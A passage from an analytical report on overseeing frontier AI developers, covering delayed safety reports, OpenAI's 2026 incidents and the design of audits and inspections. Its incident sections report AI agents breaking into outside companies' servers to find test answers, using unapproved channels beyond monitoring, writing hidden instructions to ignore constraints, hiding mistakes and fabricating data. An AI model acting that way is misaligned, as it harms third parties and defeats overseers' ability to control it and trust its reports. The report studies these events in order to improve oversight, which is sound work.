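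The clause became more important in July, when OpenAI's models attacked other companies' systems during internal testing. The attacks show that safeguards on internal use matter in practice, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, because they involved later models in a different setting.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three developers released important models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all.

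| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card, 22 days later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had run dangerous-capability tests |

Google promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them. Google's explanation for the delay in reporting, that the model was "experimental", is weak because anyone could use the model and the label doesn't change the risk of misuse.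 When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a separate report on the tests that its framework requires.

OpenAI's explanation is easier to defend, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than other models the company had already documented. But it still let OpenAI decide which releases needed a report. Researchers from competing laboratories criticised xAI's missing model card in unusually blunt terms. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had done the tests, but outsiders could not see any results until August. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published on the same day as the card.

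These delays mattered because people were already using the models while nobody outside the companies could judge the tests. None of the delays shows that a model was dangerous or that a developer hid a bad result. Under SB 53, a repeat of the Grok 4 delay could bring a fine.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives in writing that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report of 29 September. The Times saw the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

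OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its security faster.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes other warnings recorded in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Around the end of May, an internal team saw AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) passing messages through an unapproved channel and going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using that channel. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

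In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI has admitted the gap in monitoring that the employees described. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had tools that could detect what a model intended to do but did not use them in this evaluation, because it had underestimated the model, according to Yang in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI's admissions do not confirm that executives left the gap open to protect a launch date. The evidence for that is the emails and the two employees' account.

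The order in which these events became public does not flatter OpenAI.

| Incident | Became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Mid-July | Hugging Face reported a breach; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused it |
| Posts on a German wiki | 4 September | Outside researchers published a report; OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day |
| Six cases of misbehaviour in training and testing | 16 September | OpenAI published them |
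| Incident involving an Australian Medicare website | 23 September | New York Times report |
| Incidents involving US government websites | 25 September | New York Times report |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced its breach the week before OpenAI's statement. OpenAI says it had also noticed the activity. Before the end of July, it emerged that the models had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

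The wiki incident is the clearest case of one that OpenAI knew about and did not publish. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant site for German software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* reports that the company wrote it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

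*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI repeatedly disclosed incidents only after outsiders had found them. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The piece also relays a congressman's complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents, and it objects to the company's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. Koch, Turner and Scorah help whistleblowers at AI companies and are clearly not neutral.

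OpenAI's silence probably didn't violate SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company during a cybersecurity test may not meet any of these criteria. Reports to the state are also confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

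### The September disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI published six new cases of misaligned behaviour and a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing it. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes the cases, which all involved unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model in the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next flagship model, added unauthorised instructions to summaries it wrote for its own later use, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model found a leaked access key online and used it to look for companies' earnings figures, then made the figures up when it could not find them.

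The disclosure is unusually detailed, and no law clearly required most of it. But it came 11 days after OpenAI admitted to keeping quiet about the wiki. According to *“隐瞒错误”“捏造信息”……OpenAI自曝6起模型“不当行为”案例* (Jiang, 2026), the company had found the six cases over the previous six months, so it could have disclosed some of them much earlier. OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". Outsiders can now read OpenAI's description of each case, which is useful, but they still can't tell how OpenAI chose the six or how many it left out.

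### Weak practice

Much of what went wrong in 2026 looks like poor practice. In August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Limiting a costly safeguard in this way was reasonable until someone pointed out the gap, which two employees apparently did.

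OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. The technical report found that agents in one training run had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, and such rewards teach a model to repeat the behaviour. One agent copied the answer to its task from a program it was not supposed to see, and the scoring system marked this as a success.

Other developers had similar failures. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor set up a test incorrectly. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and Anthropic had not noticed at the time (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). Meta disclosed an incident in August. Yang's summary of the Times story also includes Google, and says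 that OpenAI had the most incidents and, according to experts, some of the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longtime critic who runs the AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's security and careless training, but said that the other companies were not much better.

In an earlier case, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It then explained that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the measured results looked good. OpenAI openly admitted that it was a mistake to put those results ahead of the testers' concerns.

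*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports, citing five people, that some staff raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, because executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024.

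### When a framework held its author back

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence that a safety framework can constrain the company that wrote it. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. At that level a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI therefore paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI told the White House about it voluntarily.

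OpenAI also slowed its training more broadly after the Hugging Face breach. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the breach, the early evidence about Astra and the rapid progress of its own research. In Yang's report on the paused training, Altman said that no single event had decided it, and Pachocki said that some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical and announced that the safeguards were now sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

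OpenAI gave its own flagship model the worst possible rating, which a company that only wanted to look safe would hardly have done. It also delayed the release and accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But that month, state attorneys general were asking for its documents and newspapers were widely covering the breach. The scandal gave OpenAI reasons to be careful besides its framework, so nobody can say how it would have behaved with the framework alone.

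The framework also left every decision with OpenAI. The company judged the capability, wrote the new controls, decided they were good enough and ended the pause three weeks after the first announcement. It said it would involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing, but it did not need anyone else's consent. The framework's April 2025 version calls for a halt in development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on when the controls were ready and which work continued, and neither is clear from OpenAI's public posts.

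Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, though it gave up less. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards in its policy without waiting for proof. It still released the model, with extra filters on a narrow set of biological questions. It also strengthened its protection of the model's weights, under the standard it had just narrowed.

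### Problems that developers reported themselves

Developers have sometimes reported failures that outsiders were unlikely to find. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its scaling policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and in some tests it had left out standard elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. The company judged that the lapses posed little risk. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because leaving them out makes a model look safer.

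Anthropic's search of its own records in July 2026 is a stronger example. OpenAI's news prompted the search, but the affected companies had apparently not raised the alarm, and Anthropic could have kept the result to itself. Freedman and Hadfield credit both companies for coming forward, and add that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents otherwise. They are right about that, though the conclusion suits Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed outside verification.

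OpenAI has also volunteered some unflattering results. In July 2026 it said that an internal model had kept leaving its test environment and that it had taken the model offline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the developers found out because the models mostly left to report that they had finished their work. A model that left for another reason might not have reported anything. In September OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, with a newer model, Astra. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of simulated tests, while Astra never did. The comparison advertises Astra, but OpenAI could have advertised it without publishing Sol's score.

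OpenAI has also admitted to accidentally breaking one of its own training rules, according to *AI News: OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. The rule is not to reward or punish a model for the reasoning it writes before answering, because doing so could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. Several released GPT-5 models had been rewarded or punished for their written reasoning during training. OpenAI said it found no clear evidence of harm.

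These reports are some evidence that a developer's decision-makers value safety or candour for its own sake (V in the earlier formula). They can't show how often developers keep quiet, because no one can count the problems that a developer finds and successfully hides.

### How far the investigations have got

Several authorities have demanded information from OpenAI since the Hugging Face breach. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September that he was investigating the breach, according to Jiang. California's November lawsuit, described above, goes further, but its allegations are untested.

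The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest inquiry. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began in the summer, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The FTC has announced no complaint against either company over these matters.

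Two earlier FTC inquiries were about other issues. In July 2023 the commission asked OpenAI about its data security and about false statements ChatGPT had generated about people. It has published no result. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. That order was for a study, which the commission can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

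The commission is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which it also used to sue Volkswagen in 2016 for advertising its diesel cars as clean. It could use that power to compare a developer's public statements about safety with the internal records behind them. A first violation usually leads to an order lasting up to 20 years rather than a fine, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order.

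## Choosing who inspects, who pays and what they may see

In most industries, a company that needs an outside audit chooses and pays the auditor. This gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters, and how to fix it, comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who must visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that factories paid an average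 of about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. In 2009 they randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes.

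- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

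The colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, which showed that ordinary auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), the auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% did. They reported nearly three quarters of factories as just below the limit, when only 19% were, and a reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

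Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, which averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That would still leave the average far above the limit, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and limiting the influence of their readings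 reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. Random assignment without a fixed fee might have achieved little, since auditors still could not have afforded to do the work. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment a general rule, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

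An AI regulator could copy most of this, but would have to change how it scores accuracy. Two honest teams using the same instrument should get similar readings from a factory's outlet, but they may get quite different results from an AI model if one team is better at elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. If auditors were paid for matching the re-check, a team would lose pay for finding a dangerous ability that the re-checkers had missed. It would make more sense to cut an auditor's pay only for abilities that the re-check found and the auditor did not.

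### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from risky US home loans. Analysts often told issuers how a planned mix of loans would score, and issuers adjusted the mix until it earned the grade they wanted, so the agencies were grading products they had helped to design.

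In 2015 the rating agency Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits over these ratings. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* that the agency had admitted letting the effect on its business with issuers influence when it tested and introduced updates to one of its rating models. In 2007, its staff knew that many of the underlying loans were in arrears but kept issuing good ratings.

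Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate the effect of payment from honest error. One found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Honest error also played a part, since the agencies failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

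When the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined the three largest credit rating agencies, it had trouble reconstructing how analysts had reached their decisions. According to its announcement (SEC 2008), the agencies did not always record why they had departed from their own models, or even who had taken part in a rating decision. Inspectors of AI labs should keep better records, because someone will need to check their work too.

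Congress reformed financial regulation in 2010 but did little about who pays for credit ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). A way of paying assessors is hard to change once a whole industry depends on it, so AI regulators have a good reason to decide who pays auditors while AI auditing is still small.

### Four ways to inspect an AI developer

The choice is roughly between an auditor the developer hires, an auditor a regulator assigns, a government institute, and government inspectors who work at the company.

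| Inspector | Independence | Expertise | Cost | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Weak, because the developer can replace it | Can pay well and hire specialists | About $300,000 to over $1 million per audit | The auditor wants the contract renewed or sells other services |
| Auditor assigned by a regulator and paid from a levy | Stronger, because the developer can neither choose nor dismiss it | The same specialists | The same, plus administration and re-checks | Auditors hope for later work from developers |
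| Government institute | Takes no money from developers, but may need their cooperation | Varies by country; salaries are a problem | £66 million a year for the UK's | Political pressure; staff who want jobs at the labs |
| Resident inspectors | Government pay and legal powers | Detailed knowledge of one company | Perhaps $6 million a year for two at each of six companies | Inspectors grow close to the people they see every day |

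The audit cost in the table comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as a very uncertain estimate. The figure for resident inspectors is based on an assumed $500,000 per inspector, including overheads.

**Auditors hired by developers.** Outside testing today is close to this arrangement, and money is only part of the problem. Many testers take little or no payment from developers but still need access to the next model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." A developer could therefore punish a critical evaluator by withholding access, even if it had never paid that evaluator.

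**Assigned auditors.** A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would deal with both problems if the law also guaranteed access. Drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would make it harder for the regulator to send a hostile one to a company it disliked. The list would be short. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside assessments of frontier AI, and some specialities have only a handful of teams. Insurers could pay for the audits instead of developers, since an insurer that covers a disaster wants an accurate estimate of the risk. But some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI.

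**Government institutes.** Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments cannot match private salaries or keep up with the technology, and that it is unwise to give one institution so much power over AI. Their own figures weaken the argument about expertise, since the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, while METR has 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would do the private audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

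**Resident inspectors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two inspectors at each working nuclear plant. They have offices on site, can go almost anywhere without notice and must move on after a few years so they don't become too friendly with the staff. At an AI developer, such inspectors could watch internal deployment and training, which an audit of a finished model might miss. An auditor hired to examine a release would probably not have been there when OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during an internal test.

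Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stationed inspectors at the plant for years. Its inspector general later found that the commission had let the plant's owner postpone a shutdown that would have revealed the damage, largely to spare the company the cost.

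David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He asked for layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so resident inspectors would go beyond his proposal. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

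Only the system of assigned auditors has been tested in an experiment, so it is the best starting point for regular audits. A government institute could do the re-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Resident inspectors make most sense at the few companies whose unreleased models could do serious damage.

### Why paying only for violations can backfire

A government might try to motivate private inspectors by paying them for each violation they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, explain why this could go wrong. They model a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must submit to a private regulator. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and the companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be.

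Suppose good tools cost a regulator $1 million per company and catch 80% of violations, while a regulator without them catches nothing. The government pays the regulator $2 million for each violation caught. If each company is careless and commits one violation, a regulator with good tools expects to earn $1.6 million per company, or $0.6 million after paying for the tools. But the companies notice the tools and become careful. The regulator then has nothing to catch and loses $1 million per company, so it stops buying the tools, and the companies become careless again.

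Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time, except when the government finds that they missed a violation they should have detected. With a $2 million fee, a regulator with good tools and careful clients now earns $1 million per company. A regulator without tools has careless clients and misses their violations. If the government discovers such a miss with probability x, that regulator expects to earn $2 million × (1 − x). Buying the tools is the better choice if

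x × fee > cost of the tools

which here means that x must be above 50%. This is the same calculation that a developer makes when it considers skipping a test, except that the party deciding whether to cut corners is now the inspector. A $4 million fee would bring the threshold down to 25%, but Bova and colleagues warn against very generous fees, because they can lead to heavy regulation of systems that pose little risk.

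So the government still has to find a good share of the missed violations itself. Gujarat did this with re-checks, and its auditors could earn the full bonus for correctly reporting a clean factory. The model's 50 regulators and 50 AI companies are less realistic, because a private regulator of frontier AI might have two or three clients and would be badly hurt by losing one.

### What inspectors need to see

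An independent inspector who can only use the product as a customer would will miss a lot. In the earlier example, a developer's model scored too low on its biology test, and the cause could have been refusal training, missing runs, a scoring fault or a weak method. Each kind of access helps an inspector check different explanations.

| Access | What the inspector can do | What it can reveal in the biology example |
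|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read the answers | Refusal training, if the model answers reworded questions |
| A version without safeguards, with permission to train it further | Measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Refusal training; a test method too weak to show the model's ability |
| The model's internals | Look for signs that the model recognises tests or holds back | An ability that the model hides during tests |
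| Internal documents and logs | Compare every run with the published result | Missing runs; the scoring fault |
| Company systems, including records of computing use | Look for models and training runs that nobody mentioned | A more capable version that never took the test |
| Staff | Ask who chose the method and what they knew | Whether a weak method was a mistake or a convenience |

Specialists call access to a model's answers alone *black-box* access. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reached them, such as its written reasoning, and *white-box* access covers the weights and everything the model computes. Access to documents, training data and special versions of the model is called *outside-the-box* access. An inspector who suspects selective reporting would learn more from the logs than from the weights, so white-box access is not always the most useful kind.

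As of January 2026, most outside evaluators had received only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. In a few pilots, developers also gave the UK and US government institutes, METR and Apollo Research some internal documents, the model's written reasoning or versions with fewer safeguards. Developers sometimes updated a model halfway through a test, or swapped in a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators.

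Conditions had not obviously improved by July. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model before release instead of weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with other testing groups and quickly hit its usage limit. A developer that grants such limited access can still truthfully write in its system card that outsiders tested the model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

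Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such claims easier to compare. The levels grade how much confidence an audit can justify. They describe the depth of the audit, so a company can do badly in a very thorough one.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it can establish | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
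| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results; whether the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
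| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors test several versions of a model through an interface, can switch some safeguards off and read a limited set of documents. They mostly take the company's word for the rest. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read records of release decisions and interview staff from several departments. At level 3, they get the full model and the authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer has to pay them. Level 4 adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the computer chips themselves and unannounced visits by several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms-control treaty.

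In January 2026 the best outside assessments reached level 1. One example is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the most advanced, and it expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if heavy investment began soon after the paper appeared.

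For an inspector worried about gaming, the difference between level 2 and level 3 matters most. A level 2 auditor could have caught many of Daihatsu's false entries by comparing the test reports with the laboratory's own data. But auditors at that level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. Massey, which kept hazards out of its official book and stopped work when inspectors approached, might have passed a level 2 audit. If misreporting is a serious possibility, level 2 auditors should at least have the level 3 power to follow up any concern, even outside the agreed sample.

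### Developers' objections: security, secrets and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about security, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the company's safeguards, and every additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. But much of the access an inspector needs does not require the weights to leave the company. An inspector can read logs on the company's premises, use a monitored laptop, or test a version without safeguards through a restricted connection. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments in which each side's material stays hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK's institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

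Secrecy has to protect the inspector as well. If a developer can see the test questions, it can train its next model on them, and companies often won't promise not to. A secure environment should therefore stop the developer from seeing or influencing the tests.

The trade-secret objection is partly that a careless auditor working for several developers could pass one's training methods to another. Companies considering a merger face the same risk and handle it with "clean teams", people who may read the other company's secrets but take no part in business decisions that could exploit them. An AI auditor could similarly divide sensitive material among its staff, make them liable for leaks and keep them from joining a competitor for a while. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company still refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors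 do.

Audit fees are small for the largest companies. For the developer in the earlier example, with $40 billion in yearly revenue, a $5 million audit would cost about 0.01% of sales. Delay would cost far more. If an audit held up a release by six weeks, that developer would lose about $231 million, and it would press the auditor to finish quickly. To avoid this, the auditor should start long before the release and examine the company's procedures and training as the work proceeds. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also favours earlier testing on safety grounds, since a misaligned model could do harm during training. His organisation does such testing. For a small developer, even the fee may be a serious burden, which is a reason to match the depth of the audit to the risk.

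### Independence under the White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord does not define independence, so two developers could both keep their promise of an outside audit with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from the minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews she wants. But she is right about the gap, because nothing in the Accord appears to stop a developer from hiring the firm that designed its controls, limiting the audit to its safest product and choosing a different auditor the next year.

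The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December. Anyone judging those appointments should ask for the contract, or at least for answers to these questions:

- Can the developer end the contract early or refuse to renew it after a bad report?
- Does the auditor sell the developer anything else, or do its lead staff own shares in the developer? Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting.
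- How much of the auditor's income comes from this one client?
- Can the auditor widen the scope when it finds something worrying?
- Can it report a bad result to the board committee and the public without the developer's permission?

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. AI auditors could find that limit hard to meet because the industry is so small. A firm that audited only the six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client. It would have to take on other work to meet the limit, or the limit would have to be higher for AI.

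The dispute in Congress is over whether evaluators need a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require one for those that assess the very largest developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated would not require one, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it is one of the companies that the evaluators would examine.

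Licensing auditors can keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing a licence gives auditors a reason not to be lenient. But licensing could also shrink a field that is already short of people, and a government could use it to exclude evaluators whose findings it disliked. Provisional licences for new firms and a right of appeal would reduce both problems.

Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing alone will achieve little. All of its auditors had certificates to lose, but they still passed factories that broke the law. The regulator could not punish false reports it never discovered. A licensing bill for AI evaluators therefore needs to fund re-checks, and it should specify whether developers may choose their own evaluator from the licensed list.

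## Deciding which tests and visits to announce

An inspector with good access still has to decide how much of a test's content to publish and how much notice to give the developer before a visit. These are separate choices. A school exam has a known date and secret questions, while a restaurant hygiene inspection usually has published rules and a surprise visit. AI inspectors can choose any combination, and the best one depends partly on the size of the penalties.

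### When surprise works

Police who cannot watch every road can either hide or tell drivers where they will be. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) worked out when each approach is better and applied the same reasoning to exams.

Suppose a firm has 12 safety procedures, each costing 1 to follow, and an inspector has time to check three. The firm pays a penalty for each violation the inspector finds.

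If the inspector picks three of the 12 procedures at random and keeps the choice secret, each has a 25% chance of being checked. With a penalty of 5 for getting caught, skipping a procedure costs the firm 1.25 on average and following it costs 1, so the firm follows all 12. If the inspector announces the three, the firm follows those and skips the other nine.

With a penalty of 3, the expected penalty under random checks is only 0.75, so the firm follows none of the procedures. Under announced checks, it still follows three, because skipping any of those would guarantee a penalty of 3.

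This is the earlier deterrence condition, q × d × F ≥ G, with a gain of 1 and certain detection. Random checks set q to 0.25 for every procedure, while announced checks set it to 1 for three procedures and 0 for the rest. Random checks therefore deter violations only if the penalty is at least 4. If the penalty is between 1 and 4, announced checks are better because they still deter violations of the three announced procedures. Below 1, neither kind of check deters violations. If the inspector detects only half of the violations, these limits double to 2 and 8.

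The inspector can also announce a shortlist and secretly draw the checks from it. If the shortlist has eight procedures, each with a 3 in 8 chance of a check, and the penalty is 3, the expected penalty for skipping one is 1.125. The firm therefore follows all eight.

| Penalty per violation found | Followed under secret random checks | Followed under three announced checks | Followed with a secret draw from the best shortlist |
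|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that crackdowns, short periods of unusually heavy surveillance, can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime, because spreading the same officers thinly might deter nobody.

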